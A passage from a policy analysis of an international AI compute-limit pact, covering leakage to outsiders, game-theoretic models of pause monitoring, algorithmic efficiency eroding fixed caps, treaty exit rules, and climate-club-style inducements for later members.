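Even if every signatory keeps to a compute limit, outsiders will go on developing AI. They may speed up because the signatories have slowed down, or slow down because they have less to copy. Meanwhile, better algorithms make any fixed limit less effective.

### Work that moves to outsiders

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes. Economists usually express it as a share of the cut. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%. In simulations, the rate is typically between 5% and 25% when a group of rich countries acts alone, but Aichele and Felbermayr's estimates imply a rate of about 100% for Kyoto.

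*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a review of research on carbon markets, finds that simulated leakage is lower when a policy covers more of the world's emissions. Data from actual markets show leakage through electricity trade between American states and through companies moving investment away from the EU's market and China's pilot markets. The review's evidence on trade in goods is mixed. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu find a clearer effect in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 14 manufacturing sectors across 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. When a country tightened its carbon tax or market, it imported more, and those imports produced more emissions per unit to make.

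In AI, chips could move most easily, because their owners can rent a rival any chips that a signatory gives up. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Trade data also suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

If the five leading American developers had cut capability research from 66% to 20% of their compute at the end of 2025, they would have freed about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If a quarter of these had reached China, China's total compute would have risen by about a third. The developers would probably use most of the freed chips to serve customers, but if a pact let them give up the chips instead, many could go to outsiders.

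Investors could likewise move their money from a signatory to an outsider, and researchers who want to work on the most capable models could change employers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries that researchers would move to countries that are hard to monitor. He also points out that few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme. An outsider that recruited them openly wouldn't have this problem.

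### What outsiders learn from the leaders

Restraint by the leaders can also slow outsiders down. Some of an outsider's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the companies ahead of it. It can read their papers, hire their staff, steal their models or distil them, which means training its own model on their answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

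Distillation can save a great deal of compute, but only if somebody has already trained a better model to distill. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

The number of parties that have to sign depends on whether leakage or diffusion is larger. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, restraint costs a player 2.5 and brings each of the five a benefit of 1, so three sign. Now suppose that developers outside the five will never sign, and that their response cancels part of this benefit or adds to it.

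| Response of developers elsewhere | Benefit of each player's restraint | Signatories | Joint gain for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Cancels 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| Cancels 40% | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cancels 60% | 0.4 | None | 0 |

Leakage makes the pact less useful but larger, because more members must join before it achieves enough to justify restraint. If leakage cancels more than half of the benefit, restraint isn't worthwhile even when all five sign.

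Whether leakage or diffusion is larger also affects how tempting it is to leave. A party that leaves picks up customers, staff and chips from those that stay if there is leakage, but if diffusion is strong, it has to make progress without anything new to copy. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI, but one model shows what follows if diffusion is very strong.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

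Gan models a leading country and a follower at a time when AI can already do the work of machine learning engineers. The follower advances through its own research at speed a. Diffusion also closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δ × gap/a

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9 and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind would need twelve months to catch up. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so most of the follower's progress near the end has to come from its own research.

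In the full version of the model, the follower's own research speeds up over time, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up are both judgements by AI Futures Project, not figures Gan derived from data, and the 81% is what diffusion would have to supply for both to be right. With a four-month lag, diffusion would have to supply about 94%, and with an eight-month lag about 58%. If nothing diffused, the follower would catch up in six months.

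An all-American pact would be a one-sided pause of this kind. In Gan's scenario, if the leader pauses for twelve months while safety research continues, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If the follower pauses too, the chance falls to 27%, so pausing alone achieves nearly as much. But this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the one-sided pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

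### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

The two countries can pause longer if they pause together, but each could then gain by advancing secretly. Gan assigns both countries the same payoffs, 1 for survival and another 4 for control of the technology. They split the 4 equally unless one country gets ahead and the other doesn't respond.

| What a country and its rival do | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
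|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival waits | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits and its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last number in each calculation is the cost of developing AI or of pausing. If the rival catches a secret advance in time, it starts racing again and both countries get 1.0. With a chance p of this happening, cheating doesn't pay if

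3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5

so the chance of detection has to be at least 32%. That is far below the 87.5% in the earlier pact of five with fierce rivalry, because a successful cheat gets only 28% more than it would by complying, instead of eight times as much.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the start, the leader has twelve months to react before the follower overtakes it. Monitoring with a 32% chance of detecting a violation in that time costs each country 0.86, which leaves it with a net payoff of 1.64.

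This much monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. Each country would then lose 5.2 to monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The response window then shrinks, even if both countries comply. They stop advancing but keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later can use more of them. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year.

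| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

With a shorter window, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. By month 18.9, the window has shrunk to 6.9 months and the payoff from the pact has fallen to 1.0, the same as from racing. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

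If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8. The pact wouldn't fail then, because too little of Gan's pause, which is due to end at month 36, would remain for the follower to overtake the leader. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pact could never start. Gan also finds that if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. An agreement to do equal amounts of safety research would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

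### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Gan calls the example a scenario and says that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the chances of catastrophe in the table for illustration. With the chances of catastrophe that the wider scenario implies, the pact holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower.

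The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would lose its lead but still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A government that cared only about building such AI first would have less to fear from a rival's cheating and less to gain by cheating itself.

Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months is easier to check. It matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months. But the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled only every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Refitting the model to a nine-month doubling moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 27.

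The follower's weakness matters more. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, so the leader could stay ahead indefinitely by spending 0.86% of its compute on capability research. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. If it used that compute equally well, its own research would run at about 38% of American speed, compared with 13% in Gan's example. Gan's results for stronger followers suggest that cooperation would then end between month 2.5 and month 8. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pact could never start without cheaper monitoring.

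The exact dates mean little, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. A pause gets harder to police every month if countries can keep accumulating chips. A pact that also capped the total number of chips would slow this down.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

In Gan's analysis, the response window shrinks only because of chips, but better algorithms and training data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, even if nobody buys another chip.

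Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. The standard estimate is that the compute needed in pretraining fell by a factor of three each year from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of between 16 and 60 for 2023 to 2025. It includes later stages of training and measures how little compute developers need to match what others have already done. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is its author's own estimate rather than Epoch AI's.

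The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*. This is consistent with fast progress, but the fall also reflects cheaper chips, and the figure measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

The next table shows how different rates would affect the cap of 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP in Bilge's draft treaty. The last column compares it with the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

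| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Cap needed after three years to hold capability steady | Time until a run at the original cap equals 5×10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 3.1×10²⁴ | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 27× | 9.3×10²³ | 2.7 years |
| 10× | 1,000× | 2.5×10²² | 1.3 years |
| 50× | 125,000× | 2×10²⁰ | 9 months |

If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall a thousandfold in three years, to about twelve times the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Enforcement would also become much harder. About 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed would take two months to perform 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Three years later, ten H100s could train an equally capable model in two months.

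A fixed cap would still slow progress. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With a tenfold yearly gain from better methods, developers have been getting the equivalent of fifty times as much compute each year. A fixed cap would reduce that to ten times. Counted in doublings, this removes about 40% of the growth, or about 60% if better methods contribute only a factor of three.

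The cap might do more than this if the gains from better methods depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to two innovations that help more at larger scales: the transformer model design and a better balance between model size and training data. Some of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from using a few old ideas in larger runs, which a cap would prevent. The paper's experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, however, and it extrapolates from there to 10²³.

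Better data would be harder to stop. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9× a year. That rate is well below the other estimates and comes from very small runs, but it shows that a compute cap wouldn't stop these gains.

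A cheat with ten hidden chips might not benefit from everything the leading developers have learned. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some innovations help little at small scales and may even do harm. This would delay the point at which small hidden sites become dangerous, but not prevent it.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next three years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The faster fall could come from better methods, more compute or both. But if AI systems now do much of the research, methods could keep improving quickly under a cap.

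*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress with compute held fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. In this model, whether progress accelerates doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so a limit on research compute could delay an acceleration but not prevent one.

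### Revising the limit

A pact meant to last more than a year or so therefore needs a way to tighten its limit. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and members review the limit only annually, the same cap would allow ten times as much effective compute by the next review. With quarterly reviews, it would allow 1.8 times as much.

But each review gives every member a chance to bargain or delay. The signatories could avoid some of this by agreeing at the start on a schedule of cuts that takes effect unless they vote to change it. The estimates are so far apart that such a schedule could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred after three years.

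Lifland and colleagues would adjust the limits based on measured capability. Developers might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. The government would test their models and change these shares if capability rose too fast. This avoids the need to forecast efficiency, but the signatories would have to agree on the tests.

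The parties could also try to slow the improvements themselves. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would do little once AI systems could do the research. Capping the share of compute used for capability research would be a milder restriction that also limits experiments.

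### Ending the agreement

A pact also needs rules for ending. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their rules mainly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

Finke compares several rules for when a pact should end. An agreement with no end date might continue after the danger had passed, and a government that fears being trapped may refuse to sign. A panel of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its judgement or the risks it prioritized. A fixed term is simple and easy to verify, but developers that expect it to lapse will prepare to race. They would also have more chips by then. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would increase sixteenfold during a two-year pause.

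Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. The members would then raise the limit in steps. They could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider was about to catch up.

Gan's model gives another reason to set a fixed term. A member gains nothing by cheating if it can't overtake the others before the pause ends. With Gan's original price of monitoring, a planned 36-month pause breaks down after month 18.9, but a pause of up to about 26 months should hold to the end, because no more than 6.9 months of it would remain when the response window falls to that length. Two short pacts with a decision in between may therefore be easier to keep than one long one, although the members would start the second with more chips and a shorter response window.

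Finke suggests that a member should give four months' notice before it withdraws, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took that long. This is quite short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 agreements, only 28% had a notice period of four months or less. The notice would give the other members time to prepare and would stop a member from leaving on the day it finished a secret project.

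The same delay would be harmful if it also applied to members responding to cheating. In Gan's example, a leader that had to wait four months before restarting would need a response window of almost eleven months, and cooperation would end before month four. The treaty should therefore let members suspend their own limits as soon as they establish that another member has cheated, and require notice only for other withdrawals.

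## What could bring later adopters in

If outsiders can catch up within a year or two, an early pact needs some of them to join before then. The stability test suggests they won't unless something changes their payoffs.

In the basic model, an outsider that joins a pact of k members loses k(k − 2)/2, however many players there are. To bring the outsider in, the pact would have to offer a benefit at least that large or threaten a penalty of the same size.

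| Members so far | Loss to the next player that joins | Penalty needed from each member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

A newcomer loses more by joining a larger pact, because members restrain themselves more as the pact grows. Suppose three of eight developers sign and share what economists call a club good, a benefit only members get, worth 4 to each. A fourth and a fifth developer join, but a sixth would lose 7.5 by joining, more than the club good's 4, so the pact stops growing at five. To bring in all eight, the club good would have to be worth 17.5 to each member, more than half of the 32 that each would get from full cooperation.

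Racing increases the payment needed to bring an outsider in. In the example with ρ = 6, four of five developers sign and the outsider gets 25, compared with 12.5 if it joined. The payment must therefore be 12.5, about three times as much as in the basic model. The four members would together gain 37.5 if it joined, enough to cover this, but each would then rather be the one that holds out for payment. A penalty on every outsider avoids this problem because it applies to any member that leaves.

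### Penalties for staying out

The economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed the best-known scheme of this kind, a climate club. Members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to make governments join.

Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions at four carbon prices and at tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, none joined at any price, and a club that started with the countries capped under Kyoto always collapsed. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne or less, a tariff of 2–3% was enough for full cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get all of them to join, and at lower tariffs most preferred paying the tariff to joining.

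In his worked example, the United States is deciding whether to join after all the other rich countries have, with a carbon price of $25. With no tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year inside the club and gain $7 billion outside. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion inside and lose $8.6 billion outside. Most of the benefit of joining comes from tariffs the US would collect from countries still outside, and this income would vanish once every country had joined. Even without it, the US would still be better off joining, since it would lose $1.2 billion inside the club rather than $8.6 billion outside.

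The failure at $100 is a warning about strict compute limits. The cost of joining rises steeply as the club's requirements get stricter, but the tariff's harm to outsiders stays the same. A penalty that persuades a country to accept a mild limit may therefore not persuade it to accept a strict one.

Tariffs can benefit the country that imposes them. Nordhaus's model estimates that a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises US income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%. Barrett's objection to the grim strategy, that the punishers would rather forgive, therefore has much less force against tariffs. It has more force against a refusal to sell chips, which costs the seller revenue. But a government racing a rival may not mind that loss, because the refusal also holds the rival back.

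### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that countries would first change trade law to forbid retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour drop this assumption in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (2025). In their model of 19 countries and regions, outsiders respond with whatever tariffs on members suit them best. The next table gives the highest carbon price at which every country would still join, depending on who founds the club.

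| Founders | Highest carbon price (per tonne) | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

So retaliation doesn't have to ruin a club, but the founders' share of world trade determines how much they can ask of everyone else. Membership also matters, because in the model, border taxes on carbon with no club to join achieve only 3.4% of what full cooperation would add, although that figure leaves out the deduction that has made the EU's border charge more persuasive.

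Hagen and Schneider are less hopeful about trade sanctions. In their analysis, sanctions help only if the club is already large when it introduces them and both Europe and the United States are members. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, the damage to trade can outweigh the benefit. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour may get a better result with the EU alone partly because they lower the carbon price until everybody is willing to join.

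An example shows why size matters so much. Suppose there are eight equal players, and each member and each outsider impose the same penalty on each other. If three have joined, an outsider that joins would escape three penalties but face retaliation from the four players still outside, so the penalties give it a reason to stay out. If four have joined, it would escape four penalties and face three. Penalties attract members only when more of the other players are inside than outside.

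In AI, a pact led by both the US and China would easily pass this test. A pact led by the US alone might not, because China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals and restricted their export in 2025 during a tariff dispute.

Heavier penalties also have limits. *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) finds that no tariff, however high, can produce both a high carbon tax and complete participation. In the results Bourany presents in *Sustainable Development Seminar*, the best club leaves out Russia, the Gulf countries and Nigeria. Its members pay a carbon tax of $120 a tonne, compared with an ideal of $200, and put a 90% tariff on goods from non-members. Even with that tariff, the major fossil fuel producers stay out because they would lose too much by joining.

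### Clubs that tip

A few early members can sometimes make joining worthwhile for everyone else. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther call such a group a tipping set and have argued that climate negotiations may have one.

In the all-or-nothing model, a player that adopts restraint loses 2.5 and gives every player, including itself, a benefit of 1. An outsider therefore loses 1.5 by joining, whether the pact has three members or seven. Now suppose that each member imposes a penalty of 0.4 on each outsider and that nobody retaliates. With three members out of eight players, each outsider faces penalties of 1.2, which is too little to make joining worthwhile. With four, the penalties rise to 1.6, so a fifth player joins. This raises the penalties on the remaining three until they join as well. Starting with four members instead of three therefore brings in everyone else, and each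 player ends up with 5.5.

In this example, a player that foresaw others following it would join as the fourth member, because it would get 5.5 instead of 1.8. If it expected the rest to stay out regardless, it would stay out too, because joining would get it only 1.5. The founders could make up the 0.3 difference by promising to do slightly more if it joined. Simulations of climate clubs similarly suggest that club goods and conditional promises work better together.

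The pact tips in the all-or-nothing model because a newcomer always makes the same sacrifice, which the growing penalty eventually outweighs. In the basic model, the pact stalls because the sacrifice grows faster than the penalty. If each member imposed a penalty of 1 in that model, a pact of three would grow to five of the eight players and stop. A compute pact meant to grow should therefore avoid tightening its limit each time somebody joins, even though more members would make a tighter limit worth having.

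Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate the order in which countries would join a climate club founded by the EU and the US. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the founders. Their tariffs then add to the pressure on others. Japan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia join in the fourth round, China in the fifth, and Australia and India in the sixth. The rounds are steps in a calculation and don't show how many years joining would take. The order suggests that founders should start with the outsiders that depend on them most, even if others matter more.

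### Whether time brings members in

Membership may rise by itself, as founders might hope, but ratifications are a poor guide to restraint. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) reports that the World Heritage Convention grew from 1 party to 194 and the Kyoto Protocol from 5 to 192. Most of Kyoto's parties, however, never had an emissions cap.

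Colombo and colleagues also model an agreement whose membership grows. Countries add to a stock of something that everyone values, such as a safer climate, and can join or leave the agreement at any time. The agreement sets how much weight each member gives to the others' benefits compared with its own. In an example with 120 countries and a horizon of ten periods, they compare a tight agreement, where this weight is 80%, with a loose one, where it is 20%. Their formula gives the following membership.

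| Periods elapsed | Members of the tight agreement | Members of the loose agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 30 |
| 9 | 16 | 60 |

Membership grows because the end date approaches, and the growing stock plays no part. As the end nears, each contribution has less time to pay off, so more countries have to share the benefit before contributing is worthwhile. Both agreements reach all 120 countries only in the last half-period, and everyone then stops contributing. With no end date, membership never changes. Colombo and colleagues add that an earlier model, by Rubio and Ulph, gave the opposite result, with membership falling as pollution built up.

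The advantage of the loose agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Each country in this model contributes either a fixed maximum or nothing, so a member of the loose agreement contributes as much as a member of the tight one while the agreement lasts. A loose compute pact would probably require less of its members than a tight one.

This model predicts that a compute pact with a fixed term would have the most members at the end, when joining would add little restraint. The founders can't count on outsiders joining early enough to add much restraint unless they offer or withhold something those outsiders want.

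### What an AI pact could offer or withhold

The incentives most often suggested for later adopters are advanced chips, access to frontier models, safety research and protection against attack. Different parties control these, so a pact's ability to attract later adopters depends on who founds it.

| Inducement | Who controls it | Pact of the five American developers | Pact led by the US government |
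|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few suppliers and their governments | Only some of their own designs | Yes, with allies' help |
| Frontier models | The leading developers | Yes | Yes, through domestic law |
| Safety research | Mainly the leading developers | Yes | Partly |
| Protection against attack | Governments with strong armed forces | No | Yes |

Chips are the strongest inducement because outsiders can't easily replace them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty names three bottleneck companies: Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Two of the three makers of fast memory are South Korean. The US government has a good deal of influence over all these companies, partly because they rely on American technology, but it would still need the other governments' cooperation.

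Belfield proposes a treaty built around this leverage. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. Each government could likewise refuse to let domestic companies accumulate large numbers of chips unless they submitted to oversight. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that members gained more than access to chips.

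A threat to cut off chips works only on a country that can still buy them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China already bears much of this penalty even though there is no pact for it to join. To use the restrictions as an incentive, the US would have to offer to lift some of them in exchange for a verified limit. That offer would conflict with Amodei's plan to coordinate with China while keeping the controls in place.

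Access to frontier models is a much weaker incentive to join. Developers can refuse to serve customers in countries outside the pact, but anyone can download an open-weight model that is three to eight months behind. Access is therefore worth only the difference between the two, and a compute limit would shrink that difference by slowing the leaders. Companies that agreed among themselves to refuse outsiders might also break competition law, which treats some joint refusals to deal as illegal boycotts.

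Safety research is a particularly poor benefit to reserve for coalition members. An outsider that builds a powerful model without knowing how to control it endangers the members too, so they should want outsiders to have the research. Joint projects and access to unpublished results might still help recruitment a little by attracting a company that already wanted to be more careful.

Military protection could help persuade a government to join if it fears falling behind an armed rival. A US ally might forgo its own frontier AI programme if America promised to defend it against attacks that used AI, much as several allies have forgone nuclear weapons under American protection. Only a government could make this promise, and it would attract mostly countries that already rely on America for their defence.

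### The draft agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the fullest account of how a small pact could draw in the rest of the world. Its proposed limits are much stricter than those companies have discussed. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Members would also stop research into methods that make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

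The United States and China would initially be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A technical body would track chips, check how members use them and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Other countries could join later, and the draft gives them several reasons to:

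- Only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might contribute to superintelligence without supervision.
- Members might get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
- Countries that tried to build superintelligence could face trade restrictions, visa bans and frozen assets.
- As a last resort, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

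To leave, a member would have to give twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the capacity to develop superintelligence. This is far more demanding than the four months Finke suggests. It makes the agreement more stable once countries have joined, but a cautious government may be less willing to join if it can leave only by giving up its chips.

The draft predicts that a coalition led by the two countries could attract nearly every other state because of their influence and their lead in AI. This is plausible, and Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results for a club with China among its founders also suggest it. But the prediction is a judgement that isn't based on a model or simulation, and a ban this strict resembles Nordhaus's $100 carbon price more than his $25 one. A country with no plans for frontier AI would give up little by joining, but one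 with an ambitious developer would give up nearly everything that developer hoped to do.

The governing rules may also put off such a country. According to MIRI, medium-sized training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. New members could join the council's debates if invited, but could not vote unless the two founders agreed to expand the council.

Neither the US nor China controls TSMC or ASML, so the agreement would need Taiwan and the Netherlands almost from the beginning. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, which would make a formal signature awkward. Other countries that might build frontier AI would also need to join soon, because the draft estimates that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

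MIRI imagines governments adopting all this in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels would follow, then advance notice of large training runs, then verified limits. Other countries would join only after that. The hotline that the White House began to set up in September 2026 belongs near the start of this sequence.

### Two supplier groups that grew

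Small groups of suppliers have recruited members before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls exports of nuclear materials and equipment, formed after India's nuclear test in 1974. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, does the same for missiles and their parts. Neither is a binding treaty, so both rely on members choosing to follow common rules.

| Group | Founding members | Members now | Outside it |
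|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | 48 | India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | 35 | China, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea |

The growth is encouraging, but most of it came from countries that had little reason to refuse. All 27 EU members belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and many export few nuclear goods. A few countries did have to make sacrifices to join. Argentina, for example, gave up its Condor II ballistic missile under heavy American pressure before it joined the missile regime in 1993.

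The countries whose weapons programmes most worried the nuclear group's members stayed outside it. The draft AI agreement acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Export controls probably made these programmes slower and more expensive, but they didn't stop them.

Members of a pact can weaken the incentive to join by giving outsiders its benefits. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India thus got much of what it wanted without accepting the usual conditions. It has sought to join the group since 2016, but admission requires consensus and China has objected. A compute pact could have the same two problems if its founders made an exception for a valued customer,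 or if one of them could veto a rival's membership.

Both groups also ask less of their members than a compute limit would. They restrict what members sell to others, and the nuclear powers among them kept their own weapons and missiles. They are therefore better evidence that a group can control supply than that it can persuade newcomers to restrain themselves. Recruiting members also took a long time. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, nearly thirty years after its founding, whereas an AI pact might have only a couple of years. But an AI pact would need fewer suppliers to begin with.

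### How far each inducement reaches

Most countries have no frontier developer and would lose almost nothing under a cap on training. Access to chips should bring many of them in, especially if they fear losing chips they already rely on. Countries that want to rent out large data centres to anyone who will pay have more to lose, but they also depend heavily on imported chips, so the threat to cut them off is strong. Adding all these countries would not directly restrain much training, but it would leave developers with fewer places to move their work, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did for makers of CFCs.

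Near-frontier rivals are much harder to attract. For a pact of American companies, these are the Chinese developers, which gain customers and narrow the technical gap whenever the members slow down. Access to the members' models matters little to a company that builds its own and is only a few months behind. Chips would matter a great deal, but they would also help a rival catch up, so the founders could safely supply them only to sites where inspectors could reliably check how they were used.

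The founders could also include a minimum participation clause that keeps the pact from taking effect until these rivals join, but that would work only if racing were intense enough for the pact to fail without them.

Penalties have the least effect on determined holdouts, the governments that expect to win the AI race, don't believe in the danger or care little about trade. In Nordhaus's simulations, Canada joined in 88% of the cases with a tariff, but South Africa joined in only 45% because its economy depends heavily on carbon. A government that sees frontier AI as essential to its survival would probably be even less willing to join. The threat of force isn't much more promising, since few governments would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

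The most useful lesson of the supplier groups is that a pact's members don't need a holdout's signature if they can keep it from getting enough chips to train a dangerous model. But denying chips would work for less time than denying nuclear materials did, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades.

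## Whether to sign the small pact first or negotiate widely from the start

The founders can't offer or withhold the benefits of a pact until some states have signed it, so they have to decide whom to bring in first. They could sign a demanding limit among themselves and admit others later (small and deep). They could get every important state to sign a mild limit and tighten it over time (wide and shallow). Or they could sign a demanding limit that takes effect only once certain named parties, such as the Chinese government, have also signed (a conditional pact).

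All three approaches have precedents. The EU began with six countries and now has 27. The UN climate convention of 1992 attracted nearly every country by requiring very little, and left emission caps to later treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol. Lawyers call this a framework convention. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want one for AI, with a list of follow-up agreements and deadlines for negotiating them. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is a conditional pact that can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, because the United States, China and several others haven't ratified it.

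### Starting small and keeping the terms deep

An agreement usually has to be mild to attract many members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that countries can largely avoid this trade-off if the keenest ones write the terms and the others join later. The paper examines this idea using the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements.

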